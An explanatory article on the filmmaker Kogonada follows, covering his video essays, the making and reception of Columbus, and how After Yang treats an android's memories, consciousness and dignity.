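# Kogonada, from video essayist to director of Columbus and After Yang

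## Who is Kogonada, and what did his video essays do?

Kogonada is the professional name of Park Joong Eun, a Korean-born American filmmaker. He first became known for video essays, short films that analyse other films by re-editing clips from them. He posted the first one online in January 2012. Since then he has directed four features, *Columbus* (2017), *After Yang* (2021), *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey* (2025) and *zi* (2026), as well as episodes of the television series *Pachinko* and *The Acolyte*.

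Kogonada came to the United States from Seoul as a child and grew up in the Midwest. His biographical note at Talkhouse, a website where artists write about art, describes him as "a proud immigrant". In *Film as Sushi*, a 2014 interview with Filmmaker magazine, he said his parents were creative but spent most of their days working. His father would pick up a piece of wood and tell him it was art, when all the boy saw was a branch. His father would go on about its curve and balance, and sometimes he took it home and put it on display. Kogonada later decided that his father had been teaching him a way of seeing rather than making a statement about art, as if to say that "it's our responsibility to attend to the form of things". The idea was therefore partly familiar when he came to read Marshall McLuhan and Susan Sontag, who both warned that content can blind people to form. He told the magazine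 that his own pieces are in some ways an echo of his father holding up the wood and telling him to look.

Before he made video essays, Kogonada completed most of a doctorate in critical theory. His dissertation was on time and modernity in the work of Yasujiro Ozu, the Japanese director of quiet family dramas such as *Tokyo Story*, but he stopped writing it to make films. At first he mostly made short documentaries, as he told The Creators Project in 2012, working with a partner who had also been a doctoral candidate.

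Film Fest Gent's *Video essays Tokyo Story* traces the pseudonym to Kogo Noda, who wrote many of Ozu's films with him. Kogonada was coy about this at first. He told The Creators Project only that the word was a variation on a name, in homage to his favourite director. When the interviewer guessed Noda, he said "No comment" and asked about the extra "a". Two years later he told Filmmaker that he liked the idea, which he credited to the French filmmaker Chris Marker, that your work is your work. He said his American name had always felt a little strange to see or hear, his family used a childhood nickname instead, and he had gone by yet another name as an academic. He also said he was not hiding, and he attended screenings. In 2018 he said the choice also had to do with being Asian American and with an immigrant's power to name himself.

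### From Breaking Bad to Criterion

Kogonada's first piece, *Breaking Bad // POV*, runs two minutes and forty-five seconds. He was watching the television crime drama with his wife when he noticed a recurring camera perspective and thought the shots would cut well together, he told Nashville Scene in 2015. He had made a supercut, a montage of many clips that share one feature, though he had not heard the word until people used it for his video. By the end of August 2012, still anonymous, he had posted four more: Wes Anderson's overhead shots, Quentin Tarantino's shots from below, the heightened sounds in Darren Aronofsky's films, and Stanley Kubrick's symmetrical compositions.

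Kogonada's first commission came in early 2013 from *Sight and Sound*, the film magazine of the British Film Institute (BFI), for a video on the Japanese director Hirokazu Kore-eda. In the accompanying text, *The world according to Koreeda*, he argued that films of escape spoil our taste for ordinary life, and that a few directors restore it. He had once shown a class Edward Yang's *Yi Yi*, a long and gentle film about a Taipei family, and one student compared it to watching paint dry. Kogonada answered that the comparison holds only if human existence is like watching paint dry, then half conceded the point, since everyday life does seem slow to us. In his reading, death is present in all of Kore-eda's films and gives everyday life its weight. The video's narration has the same theme, and Crooked Marquee's *How Kogonada's Video Essays Inform His Films* quotes him on characters "choosing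 the familiar over the fantastic".

He seems to have got rather lost in that project. While editing it, he kept hearing an imaginary conversation between two people who watch all of Kore-eda's films in a single day. He eventually published the conversation as *You, Me, and Hirokazu* (2017), written as the memory of an event that never took place.

The Criterion Collection, a US publisher of classic and art films on disc, contacted Kogonada after Peter Becker, who runs it, saw some of the videos. Kogonada told Filmmaker that he used to visit a bookshop just to touch the spines of Criterion's DVDs, so he said yes. By 2014 his working life centred on the essays. On 17 July that year, the magazine put him on its annual list of emerging independent filmmakers (Luers, 2014, *Filmmaker Magazine Reveals 25 New Faces for 2014*). According to Filmmaker's *Come See 25 New Faces Screen and Talk at the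 IFC Center*, a New York screening in September included two of his works because they were so different: *TEMPO // BASHO*, a split-screen piece on Ozu that he made for a cinema rather than a laptop, and *Against Tyranny*, an essay on the role of narrative in Steven Soderbergh's career.

### How What Is Neorealism? works

The essay scholars discuss most is *What Is Neorealism?*, a video of just under five minutes that he made for *Sight and Sound* in May 2013. Neorealism was the Italian film movement of the 1940s and early 1950s that showed ordinary lives, often in real locations, and critics have never agreed on exactly what defines it. Kogonada approached the question through an accident of film history.

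In 1952 David O. Selznick, the Hollywood producer of *Gone with the Wind*, became fascinated by neorealism and set out to make a film with Vittorio De Sica, the director of *Bicycle Thieves*. Selznick's wife, Jennifer Jones, played a married American who tries to end an affair with a young Italian, played by Montgomery Clift, before her train leaves Rome. De Sica's version, *Terminal Station*, came out in Italy in 1953 and ran for 90 minutes. Selznick disliked it, recut it to 63 minutes and released it in America as *Indiscretion of an American Wife*. ComingSoon's *What is Neorealism?* gives both running times.

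This is close to a controlled experiment, because the two versions share the actors, the railway station and the footage, and differ mainly in the editing. Most comparisons of a neorealist film with a Hollywood film involve differences in nearly everything, from the script and the actors to the budget. In his opening narration, which Open Culture (2015) quotes, Kogonada says he would like to build a time machine, travel to Italy around 1952, and have De Sica make a film with Hollywood stars and a domineering Hollywood producer, in the hope of a clash so great that it yields two cuts of the same film. He then reveals that this clash actually happened.

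The two versions run side by side on screen. The pictures match while both editors hold a shot. When only one editor cuts, the pictures separate, and one of them freezes or races along until they match again. *Film Studies in Motion* (Van den Berg and Kiss, 2016), a book-length study, describes this as a comparison of shot lengths, with frame counts and graphics laid over the images. In *Creator's Statement*, a commentary on the piece, the film scholar Christian Keathley also notes the single words, often in italics and brackets, that Kogonada sets across both pictures at once.

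Selznick added titles and a handwritten letter to the opening so that the audience would quickly know who the woman was and what was wrong. A little later, Jones's character sits in the telegraph office, composing a message to her lover. In De Sica's version we also see and hear other people sending telegrams, but Selznick cut them. Kogonada said in a radio interview, Texas Public Radio's *Neorealism Goes Hollywood* (2013), that Selznick thought these people played no role in the plot and distracted from the two stars, one of them his wife, and that removing every such moment made the film more efficient. Elsewhere, De Sica lets a shot linger where Selznick cuts back to Jones sooner. ComingSoon identifies these "in-between moments" as the real subject of the essay.

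Selznick shortened some scenes less than others. When the lovers sit down in a quiet restaurant to talk about their breakup, in very tight close-ups, the two versions are almost the same. Selznick trimmed some dialogue but kept many of the longer takes. According to Keathley, the narration says that Selznick always preferred shorter takes, which was true compared with De Sica. But Kogonada said on the radio that Selznick liked long takes more than a lot of producers did, and that this was perhaps what drew him to neorealism. So impatience with length can't fully explain his cuts. He was willing to let a shot run long if it stayed on the stars, but not if it spent time on anyone else.

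Kogonada told Nashville Scene that he wanted to avoid defining neorealism precisely in words and to offer "an active sense of neorealism through a visual comparison". Middlebury's *Sample Video Commentary*, written for a university course, explains that the split screen makes the viewer sit through De Sica's extra seconds and feel them run past the Hollywood norm. A written description of the longer shots can't give the reader that experience. Kogonada states the underlying idea in *What is neorealism?*, his short introduction on the BFI's website. "Every cut is a form of judgment," he writes, because it separates what matters from what doesn't.

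The experiment covers only one film and two editors, and the film is unusual for neorealism because its two leads are glamorous Americans. Keathley admires the piece but calls the title "something of an error", since there is more to neorealism than one feature of how it tells a story. That seems right, because the comparison is good evidence about what De Sica valued and Selznick did not, but much weaker evidence about a movement.

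### Kubrick, Ozu, Bresson and Linklater

Most of the other essays accumulate examples instead of comparing two versions. *Kubrick // One-Point Perspective* gathers shots in which the lines of the scene converge on a single vanishing point, as they do down a long corridor. Slate's *Tunnel Vision* (2012), published the day the video went up, points out that Kubrick also liked to put his subject directly over that point, in the centre of the frame. Kogonada cut the shots fast, to the driving music from Aronofsky's *Requiem for a Dream*, and drew lines over some of them. He made the video on his own initiative, months before anyone commissioned him.

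*Ozu // Passageways*, also from 2012 and also his own idea, is slower. It collects shots of people walking through alleys and hallways, shown in split screen and set to a piece by Ólafur Arnalds and Nils Frahm. On his website, Kogonada calls these places "the in-between spaces of modern life" and says that Ozu resides there. Ozu treats an alley as somewhere to pass through, where another director might use it for suspense. Kogonada later described the video as a sketch for *TEMPO // BASHO*.

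Criterion commissioned *Hands of Bresson* (2014), four minutes of close-ups of hands from the films of Robert Bresson, the austere French director. Macaulay (2014) remarked that its drama is palpable even though it shows no faces. Filmscalpel's *Hands of Bresson* explains that Bresson believed nearly all our gestures are mechanical, and that he had his performers move and speak without adding emotion, the way a pianist might play mechanically and wait for the feeling to come. If he was right, hands are a good place to look for emotion that his actors' faces don't show, and the supercut is a small test of that idea because it leaves the faces out.

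*Linklater // On Cinema & Time*, another commission from *Sight and Sound*, breaks the pattern because Richard Linklater has no signature shot to collect. Linklater filmed the same two actors as the same couple in *Before Sunrise*, *Before Sunset* and *Before Midnight*, at nine-year intervals. In the accompanying article, *The long conversation*, Kogonada places Linklater's distinction in the films' "DNA" and not on their surface. He wanted to capture the effect of watching people age in actual time, which he compares to winemaking. According to a student commentary from Middlebury, he used scraps of a telephone interview with Linklater in place of explanatory narration and brought in François Truffaut's films about Antoine Doinel, whose actor also grew up on screen. He also laid dialogue from *Before Sunrise* over pictures from the later films, so that the voices are years younger than the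 faces.

### The complaint about the missing thesis

Van den Berg and Kiss doubt whether Kogonada's video essays make arguments. They describe a supercut as a video that makes one observation, states it in the title and then shows examples. In their chapter on the form, they say his early videos fit this description. Each title joins a subject and a feature with a double slash, and the videos are set to music, list no works cited and leave the thesis implicit. Their sharpest phrase, "the lack of a clearly formulated thesis", is about another video-maker, Ali Shirazi, who laid golden-ratio diagrams over *There Will Be Blood*. They are kinder to *What Is Neorealism?*, finding its method sound and its presentation convincing. But they write that the conclusion is "left up in the air", because Kogonada ends by saying that asking what neorealism is means asking what cinema is.

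They also worry more generally that almost no video essay can stand without a written text beside it, though Kogonada did write such texts for his Kore-eda, neorealism and Linklater pieces. Another of their worries is that playing with the form crowds out the analysis. In March 2014 he posted *Wes Anderson // Centered*, with a dotted line down the middle of the screen to show how exactly Anderson balances his frames. Two days later a film student reposted it with one half folded over the other, and two days after that somebody turned it into a kaleidoscope. By then, they observe, the video revealed little about Anderson.

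Kogonada never answered the book directly, but his best replies predate it. He told Nashville Scene that words are "biased toward ideas and abstractions", which makes text the right medium for theory, but that in a visual essay he treats them as supplementary and tries to challenge ideas through juxtaposition. He compared the work to making sushi, where everything depends on what you select and how you cut it. He had tried several times to make something about Paul Thomas Anderson but had never been satisfied: "Just cataloging a style isn't interesting to me." In 2012 he told The Creators Project that he had gone through Kubrick's films once, without taking notes, and that he cared less about documenting every example of a technique than about making something "attuning and visually interesting".

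As a defence of the Kubrick video, this concedes a lot. A montage made only of centred corridors can't show how often Kubrick framed shots differently, and a scholar who wanted to establish a habit would have to count. *Tarantino // From Below* is also hard to describe as anything but a catalogue. The complaint is weaker against *What Is Neorealism?*, because Selznick's version shows the alternative and the viewer can check each difference as it appears. But that essay doesn't show how its argument extends from one film to a whole movement, even in its last line.

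Kogonada told Filmmaker that he was first drawn less to film analysis than to the aesthetic possibilities of remixing, and that he might still lean that way. In the same interview, he said he hoped to make something feature-length soon, either a series of pieces, "sushi style", or a single work that might tell a story.

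## How did he carry the essays into his first feature, Columbus?

Kogonada expected his first feature to be a long essay film, because he thought that would be easiest to make. He told Film Independent, in *Video Essayist Kogonada Makes His ‘Columbus’ Feature Debut* (2017), that he had notes for two or three of them but turned to fiction when somebody offered him the chance. At that point he had no setting, but he had a theme, the burden children feel towards their parents, both when the child is about to leave home and, much later, when the parent is about to die.

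The setting came from an article about Columbus, Indiana, a city of fewer than 50,000 people surrounded by cornfields. It has dozens of modernist buildings, with the plain geometry and large areas of glass typical of that style. According to Ventura's *Modern Love*, a local industrialist, J. Irwin Miller, wanted to attract highly educated people to his company in the mid-twentieth century, so he helped pay for public buildings by architects such as I. M. Pei, Eliel Saarinen and his son Eero.

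Kogonada visited the town with his wife and children. He told AnOther, in *The Extraordinary Cinematic Ode to Modernism That You Need to See*, that he found it "enchanting and sad and beautiful" and knew almost at once that he wanted to film there. For him, the buildings and the story about parents were both about absence. He told the film programmer Jason Wood that a "feeling of impending absence" weighs on the children in the film, and that the town's architects had tried to find meaning in empty space.

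The film opens at the Miller House, which Eero Saarinen designed for the industrialist. A Korean professor of architecture, in town to give a lecture, collapses in the garden and falls into a coma. His son Jin (John Cho), who translates books in Seoul and hasn't spoken to his father for more than a year, flies in and has to wait. Casey (Haley Lu Richardson) is nineteen, shelves books in Pei's library and had planned to attend the lecture. She meets Jin over a cigarette and starts showing him her favourite buildings. Deborah Berke, an architect with a building in the town, has offered to help her get into college, but Casey won't go because her mother is recovering from methamphetamine addiction and Casey is afraid to leave her alone.

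As the BFI noted in its review, both parents have neglected their children, with opposite results. Jin thinks he owes his father very little, since the professor gave his attention to buildings, while Casey thinks she owes her mother nearly everything. When Jin tells her that she could do a lot better, she asks, "Than taking care of my mom?" He has no experience of that kind of devotion. They never become a couple, but by the end they have more or less changed places. Casey leaves to study architecture, and Jin stays near the hospital.

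### Making it and selling it

The essays helped to get the film made. According to Dazed's *Columbus is a movie about architecture that is, somehow, mesmerising*, the Hollywood producer Chris Weitz noticed Kogonada because of the Kore-eda video. They exchanged Twitter messages and then emails before Kogonada sent a screenplay. Weitz passed it to Cho, then best known for *Star Trek* and the *Harold & Kumar* comedies. Cho told Nashville Scene that the script seemed to capture things that happen off screen in most movies, and that he couldn't think of anyone to direct it except somebody like Linklater. After looking at the video essays on Kogonada's website, he thought Kogonada might be the right director.

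Several financiers turned *Columbus* down because they didn't want to back an Asian-American male lead. Producer Danielle Renfrew Behrens's company, Superlative Films, eventually put up $700,000. Kogonada wrote, directed and edited the film. He gave his team a book of reference images from Ozu, Michelangelo Antonioni and Jun Ichikawa's *Tony Takitani*, and about ten days before the shoot he went through the locations with his cinematographer, Elisha Christian. They had 18 days to film in the summer of 2016. He told Nashville Scene that he planned to find "a few really great compositions" and make the scenes work inside them. This suited his taste, and it must also have suited the schedule, since every new camera position takes time to set up and light. He had a first cut after three weeks of editing.

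*Columbus* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2017. The reviews were excellent, but the offers for distribution rights were disappointing. According to Jess Fuselier's *Distribution Case Study*, the producers had hoped for an advance of up to a million dollars for worldwide rights, and the best bid was $150,000 for North America. They refused it and joined a new Sundance Institute scheme that gave film-makers a marketing grant and a guaranteed minimum price for streaming rights. In return they had to share their results, which is why the film's accounts are public.

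*Columbus* opened in New York and Los Angeles on 4 August 2017, not 11 August as some references say. Ciampaglia's *In 'Columbus,' Filmmaker Kogonada Begins a New Conversation About Modernism* reported the opening on 8 August. The team had planned for 16 local markets and ended up in 78. Advertisements aimed at architecture enthusiasts did badly, but two 20-second clips that Kogonada put together from behind-the-scenes footage did well. The film took $1,014,533 in American cinemas and about $1.1 million worldwide, but cinemas keep most of the ticket price. By March 2018 the team had received about $665,000 from all sources, less than the $730,000 they had spent on the production and the festival, even though grants and gifts had covered the marketing.

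### The question at the bank

Early in the film, Casey takes Jin to her second-favourite building, a one-storey glass bank that Eero Saarinen designed in 1954. They stand outside while she recites its history in the voice of a tour guide. Jin interrupts to ask why she likes it. She answers that it was one of the first modernist banks in the United States. He asks whether she likes it "intellectually, because of all the facts". She says no, it moves her. Jin is delighted and asks what moves her about it.

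Kogonada then cuts to the inside of the bank. Through the glass wall we see Casey outside, facing us and talking. Her hands move as she looks for the words and her face lights up, but we hear only music by the Nashville duo Hammock.

Kogonada had written that every cut is a judgment. This one comes just when the viewer most wants to hear Casey's answer. It removes the answer but keeps her face on screen, whereas *Hands of Bresson* had left faces out. Film-makers usually keep the camera on one side of an imaginary line through a scene, so that viewers don't lose their bearings. Ozu often crossed it, and the BFI notes that Kogonada regularly does the same. At the bank he crosses it by moving the camera inside the building. From there we can see very little of what Casey admires, so we have to watch her admiring it.

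He told Nashville Scene that the film drew on "my own struggle as someone who has intellectualized a lot of things". He added that he was making room for the way things can affect us before we interpret them, not attacking the intellect.

Some critics questioned the decision to mute Casey's reply to Jin. Cleveland Review of Books' *Artification and Education in Kogonada's "Columbus"* argues that her feeling is important and her words aren't. I wouldn't go quite that far, because Jin has asked a good question, and muting the reply could easily be a way for a writer to avoid writing it. But Kogonada does write an answer later. One night, when her mother hasn't come home, Casey takes Jin to a different bank, a glowing glass box by Berke, and tells him that she used to come and look at it when her mother was using drugs, and that she found it "weirdly comforting". Her spoken answer is about her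 life and has very little to do with design. In Slant Magazine's *Kogonada Talks Columbus, Formalism, Ozu, & More*, Kogonada said that Casey responds to minimal, empty buildings because of the chaos at home, and that she doesn't fully understand this herself.

In a scene that The Architect's Newspaper counts among the film's most powerful, glass again separates Casey from what she is looking at. She stands in the dark outside a brightly lit office, phones one of the cleaners inside, and learns that her mother has been lying to her again.

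### Doorways, corridors and an empty frame

The opening scene has the clearest example of a shot that outlasts its action. The professor stands at a distance in the garden, under an umbrella, and then walks out of the frame. The camera stays where it is until his colleague Eleanor (Parker Posey) runs towards him in a panic. The wait makes the viewer notice the empty garden just before learning why it is empty. De Sica might have waited too, but Selznick would surely have cut to the old man.

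The camera rarely moves in *Columbus*. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Coming of Age in Columbus* points out that it first does so when Casey and Jin meet on opposite sides of an iron fence. They walk along it in step, talking, and the camera travels with them until they reach the opening. Such a shot would go unnoticed in most films, but after so many still ones it draws attention to the start of their friendship.

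Anyone who has seen the essays will easily spot other borrowings. An alley behind Casey's house runs to a distant vanishing point, as in the Kubrick video, but she strolls down it smiling at her neighbours. Kogonada had made a Criterion essay about mirrors in Ingmar Bergman's films, and he shows a tense conversation between Jin and Eleanor entirely in reflections, in a single take. The film also has corridors in the hotel and in Casey's house, and people keep appearing in doorways. Jonathan Romney writes in Film Comment's *Film of the Week* that the film almost seems to contain "a hidden Kogonada supercut of itself".

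Kogonada doesn't copy his models very closely. Crooked Marquee observes that he tends to fit the whole building into the shot and let people stand wherever that leaves them, rather than centring them as Kubrick and Wes Anderson do. The BFI connects this with Casey's remark that Eliel Saarinen's church is asymmetrical but "still balanced". For instance, Jin and Casey sit off to one side of a flight of steps, or face each other evenly across the roof of a car while the building behind them is off centre.

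### Seeing the shape of nothing

When Casey complains that few people in Columbus care about the architecture, Jin replies that "you grow up around something and it feels like nothing". Kogonada made much the same point in 2017, telling Ciampaglia that we move through buildings every day until "they almost become invisible to us". He wanted viewers to feel the buildings as places where people live and work, so traffic crosses the red bridge and tour groups wander past the churches.

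He also thought architecture could make emptiness visible. Empty space has no shape of its own, but a wall or a beam gives it an edge. "Emptiness is literally constructed", he told Ciampaglia. The film's best illustration is the City Hall, where two long arms of brick extend towards each other in mid-air and stop a few feet apart. Kogonada holds the shot for a very long time by Hollywood standards, and the viewer eventually starts looking at the gap. He told Nashville Scene that such spaces might carry some emotion without standing for a specific message.

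This effect depends on people. "You can only feel absence if you really appreciate presence," Kogonada told Slant Magazine. He credited Ozu with making viewers care about the characters first, so that they miss them when the room is empty. He thought some directors who admire Ozu's slowness turn it into a test of patience. Ventura considers a shot of the empty hall in Casey's house one of the most affecting in the film, though the hall is architecturally ordinary.

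His emphasis had shifted slightly, from absence to the person looking, by the time he gave an interview nine years later, in October 2026, about *zi*, in which he returned to strangers wandering through a city. He told Daniels (2026), in *Kogonada*, that *Columbus* "is partly about seeing", and in particular about how seeing opens up worlds that were invisible before. His example was space, which architecture makes visible "if we have the eyes to see the shape of nothing". He warned that he was using "about" loosely.

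Casey's colleague Gabriel (Rory Culkin) gives an everyday version of this in the library. He says that people who love video games and are bored by books are said to have short attention spans, while people who love books and are bored by games are praised for long ones. He concludes that the real difference is in what interests them, and asks whether we are losing interest in everyday life. Kogonada had made much the same argument to the student who was bored by *Yi Yi*.

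Kogonada doesn't think this kind of seeing requires an education. He told Wood that it "doesn't belong to a certain class" and that privilege may even get in the way. He was less sure how much good it does. In the film, Jin says that architecture's power to heal is a lie architects tell themselves. When an interviewer from Dazed asked Kogonada where he stood, he said he had no definitive answer, but that he could feel himself believing in that power as he talked, "because I want it to matter".

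### What the critics made of it

Fuselier reports that 98% of the reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable throughout the film's release, and Romney called it one of the best American debuts in ages. Justin Chang, in the Los Angeles Times (2017), conceded that it might test viewers' attention spans, but thought it did so to sharpen their perception. Kogonada had predicted in The Austin Chronicle's *Building Emotion* (2017) that some people "won't be patient with it".

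The more serious reservations are about the writing. Ventura found the film "a little too studied in its smallness", its plot predictable, and one or two of its experiments with sound unsuccessful. Romney thought the dialogue was sometimes too knowing, and was a little disappointed that such a restrained film ends with a hug. The Los Angeles Review of Books criticised some of Jin's questions for being there only to tell us about Casey. I think that complaint applies even to the bank scene, where Jin behaves rather like a good interviewer.

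These are faults in plot and dialogue, which an essayist who works with other people's footage gets little chance to practise. Ventura responds that it hardly matters whether Casey and Jin say anything original about art, because the pleasure is in hearing two people talk about it earnestly and without embarrassment. Richardson's performance provides much of that pleasure, and it is also evidence against the criticism that everything is too studied. Kogonada let the actors decide how long the silences should last. He told Slant Magazine that working with actors was the part of the job he hadn't fully known beforehand and was most eager to do again.

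## What does After Yang say about an android's memory and worth?

Kogonada adapted his second feature from Alexander Weinstein's story "Saying Goodbye to Yang," which first appeared in the webzine *Zahir* in April 2010, according to Author Wars' *Saying Goodbye to Yang*, and then in Weinstein's 2016 collection *Children of the New World*. The producer Theresa Park had the rights to a different story in the book, but Kogonada didn't want to film it, so she told him to try the others. Before writing the script, he visited Weinstein at home in Michigan. He told Dean, in *Cinematic Ingredients*, that Weinstein made him tea, cooked him a meal and gave him full permission to make the story his own.

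Jim, the narrator, is an overworked white father in suburban Michigan. He and his wife have bought Yang, a robot built like an eighteen-year-old boy, to look after their adopted Chinese daughter, Mika, and teach her "Fun Facts" about China. At breakfast one morning, Yang starts slamming his head against the table. Jim drives him to a cheap repairman, who can't save him but suggests keeping his voice box. According to SuperSummary's study guide *Saying Goodbye to Yang*, Jim remembers raking leaves with Yang and having a beer with him afterwards, and realises he thinks of him as a son. The family holds a funeral, and Yang's puzzled voice comes from the box, asking his little sister where they are going.

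Jake (Colin Farrell), the father in *After Yang*, runs a failing tea shop. Yang (Justin H. Min) is a "technosapien", the film's word for a humanlike robot. He breaks down after dancing with Jake, Jake's wife Kyra (Jodie Turner-Smith) and Mika in an online contest for families of four. Jake bought him from a reseller that has since closed, so the warranty is worthless, and his partly organic body will soon start to decompose. Russ, a backstreet repairman, opens him up and finds a tiny device that he takes for spyware. A museum specialist tells Jake that it is a memory bank, which stores brief moments that Yang recorded.

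Jake starts watching Yang's memories and keeps seeing a young woman he has never met. She turns out to be Ada (Haley Lu Richardson, who played Casey in *Columbus*), a clone who used to visit Yang while the family was out. Deeper in the memory bank, Jake finds that Yang lived with another family long ago and was close to the woman Ada was cloned from. He and Kyra eventually agree that Yang's body shouldn't go on display in the museum, but that other people should be able to see his memories.

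In the short story, as Kogonada told Science & Film's *Director Interview*, Yang has no memory bank and the father only recalls his own memories. The film also adds Ada. Weinstein does hint at a private life when Jim finds dead butterflies and moths by the window in Yang's room, along with something Yang had been making out of matchsticks. Kogonada built much of his film on hints like these. Jake had thought of Yang as a child, but "it turns out he was more of a grandfather", Kogonada said in The Playlist's *Kogonada Talks His Gorgeous New Sci-Fi Film 'After Yang'*. The story's family keeps Yang's voice, which still recites facts about China, while the film's family keeps his memories of what he looked at.

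Kogonada also cut back the racism. In the original story, the United States has invaded North Korea, and Russ calls Yang Korean, then says "Same thing" when Jim corrects him. Kogonada didn't want Russ to be a caricature. In /Film's *After Yang's Colin Farrell And Director Kogonada On The Beauty Of Ordinary*, he said that he had identified with Yang and preferred to explore what Yang makes of his own identity.

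### A few seconds at a time

Yang can keep only a few seconds of each day. To see what he kept, Jake puts on dark glasses and finds himself among points of light that look something like a galaxy with trees in it. Each point he picks opens into a clip of about three seconds. In one, Mika runs through a wood. Others show sunlight falling on a piece of fruit, or Yang looking at himself in a mirror.

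Kogonada didn't want this space to look like a computer desktop and asked the visual artist Raoul Marks to design it. The clips needed no effects. According to Max Weinstein's *After Yang*, in American Cinematographer, the cinematographer Benjamin Loeb shot them with the camera on his shoulder, at about Min's eye level, through an old Canon zoom lens. He also gave them a narrower frame than the rest of the film, so viewers can tell at once whose view they are seeing.

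The time limit on Yang's recordings was Kogonada's idea. He said in The Film Stage's *kogonada on After Yang* that he wanted to know what "the accumulation of those memories" could reveal about someone we don't know. A robot that recorded everything would show Jake only where it had been, but Yang has to choose what to record, so his choices are evidence of what he cared about. Kogonada had once written that every cut is a form of judgment, and Yang judges as an editor does when he chooses what to record.

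Yang's memories resemble Kogonada's video essays more closely when Jake asks to see every clip that contains Ada's face, because the result is a supercut. Kogonada told Hullfish, in *Art of the Cut*, that he had always avoided dissolves, almost "as a point of pride", but that a plain sequence of clips made Yang and Ada's relationship feel too brief. The sequence worked once he used dissolves. From the clips of his daughter, Mika, Jake sees how closely Yang paid attention to her and how much of her childhood he missed himself.

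### Tea and butterflies

The parents' own memories look and sound quite different. In one, Jake and Yang taste tea, and Yang asks why Jake loves it. Jake imitates Werner Herzog's voice as he quotes the documentary *All in This Tea*, and says no words can express what tea is like. Yang knows every documented fact about Chinese tea but finds this isn't enough. "I wish I had a real memory of tea in China," he says, as quoted in MEL Magazine's *Kogonada Is Totally Fine with Never Finding Truth*.

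When Casey recites a building's history outside the bank in *Columbus*, she also feels something about the building. Yang suspects that he has only the facts, and this bothers him. He can perfectly replay anything he has recorded, but he wants a memory of a place he has never seen.

We hear some of the lines in this conversation twice, the second time from another angle and in a slightly different tone. Kogonada shot the whole scene from both sides in several takes, without telling the actors why, and then cut between the takes. He thinks of remembering as a kind of audition, in which Jake tries different readings of a line until one seems right. When he remembers the conversation, Jake is much fonder of Yang than he was on the day they drank the tea. Kogonada told Hullfish he didn't know whether an objective shot of the conversation would feel "as intimate, quiet, or loving".

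One of Yang's memories prompts one of Kyra's. She sits where he sat when he recorded it, sees what he was looking at, and realises that it dates from just before they talked about butterflies and death. She turns her head, as he did, and her memory of the conversation begins.

Min worried that a robot shouldn't be so emotional, but Kogonada told him to do a take of the scene without thinking about it. Min began to cry, and apologised afterwards. Kogonada used the tears, then returned to a calmer take. He told Lee, in *Kogonada on creating ‘After Yang’ and finding a universal truth*, that he knew at once how much the crying would deepen the memory "and complicate it".

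We can't tell whether Yang cried, because Kyra may be projecting her own sadness onto him. Kogonada has marked as unreliable the scenes that most strongly suggest Yang has feelings, and the reliable clips last a few seconds and come without explanation. Yang's own words are ambiguous too, as when he says he has lost his train of thought. Kogonada, who wrote the line, doesn't know whether it's true or whether Yang says it to put people at ease. The best evidence that Yang has an inner life is therefore his choice of clips, which suggests one but doesn't prove it.

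### Recording less

Yang's clips never change, but Kogonada told Doherty (2022), in *Kogonada and Justin H. Min on After Yang*, that a human memory "will change on you" each time you recall it. He cites research for this claim, and psychologists have found that recalling an event can alter the memory of it, though probably not every time. Kogonada also says that Jake and Kyra have "sweetened" their memories.

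Kogonada prefers human memory to an android's. He told Turner, in *After Yang Director Kogonada Explores the Inevitability of Alienation*, that people record things so they won't forget them, but "there's something that's also lost in that certainty". When his children were younger, he filmed them because he was afraid of not remembering. He told Bodrojan, in *Memory Bank*, that he deliberately stopped because he had come to value how memory lets some events go and reshapes others.

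His film seems to suggest the opposite, since Jake recovers his daughter's childhood only because Yang recorded it. But Yang records only a few seconds a day, much less than most parents with a phone, so he has nearly all of his time to be with Mika.

### Being on, and being other

Kogonada made his broadest statement about artificial beings in the Science & Film interview. He said that once something is "on", it "has a kind of consciousness", and that for a human, a clone, an AI, an animal or a tree "there is some significance to being off". He described this as an idea in the background of the film. The claim about being off is much easier to accept, because the end of an old tree can matter even if the tree never felt anything. The claim about consciousness, taken literally, would make Jake's self-driving car conscious, and Kogonada offers no way of ruling that out. It works better as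 advice to start by assuming that Yang matters and then to look at him closely.

He also doubts that a robot would want to be human. Human beings seem to be here by accident and struggle to find a purpose, he said, whereas a robot knows that somebody built it, and why, which might be satisfying. In the film, Jake asks Ada whether Yang ever wished he were human. TheWrap's *On ‘After Yang’* quotes her answer, "That's such a human thing to ask, isn't it?" Yang's makers designed him to be Chinese, and he would like that to mean something.

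Weinstein isn't Asian, and it took Kogonada a moment to notice that Yang isn't either, because Yang is a manufactured idea of Asianness. Kogonada found this surprisingly easy to identify with, as an immigrant who has often felt too Asian or not Asian enough. Min's bowl haircut was a deliberate part of the construct, because many Westerners picture Asian people that way.

Making the android Asian carried an obvious risk of repeating the stereotype of Asians as robotic, which Kogonada knew about. Synapsis (2024) notes that several reviewers linked the film to techno-Orientalism, the habit of imagining a frightening future full of Asian robots, but sees it as a film about care and healing. Kogonada told Potier, in *Kogonada & Justin H. Min*, that he liked the irony of an Asian robot with perhaps "the richest interior life" of all the characters, which is a good reply to a stereotype that assumes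 Asians have no inner life.

Kogonada is more worried about surveillance than his gentle film might suggest. He told Science & Film that Russ's theory about spyware is "not unfounded" and that the subject needs a real conversation. In the film, Russ is wrong about the device's purpose, but the manufacturer did put a hidden recorder in people's homes and then deny that it existed.

On 8 April 2022, Kogonada discussed the film in Los Angeles with Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California. When asked how close we were to a real Yang, Matarić said, "Not close at all!", according to Film Independent's *Kogonada and A.I. Expert Maja Matarić Talk 'After Yang'* (2022). ChatGPT came out less than eight months later, and long, searching conversations with machines are now ordinary, but we still can't build a body like Yang's.

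Kogonada contrasted the loss of Yang with the loss of a vacuum cleaner, and Matarić replied that the gap is smaller than he might think. When a Roomba breaks, many owners refuse a replacement because they want their own back. The family's grief is therefore weak evidence of Yang's worth, since people evidently grieve for vacuum cleaners too. That may be the best justification for the memory bank, which gives Jake a reason to value Yang that doesn't depend on how much the family misses him.

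Matarić laughed at worries about privacy, saying we had already given it up, but she wanted to know whose interests lie behind the programming of such machines. She also mentioned that people have bullied some robots and that bystanders have rescued others. Kogonada said he was interested in what brings dignity to beings we treat as other.

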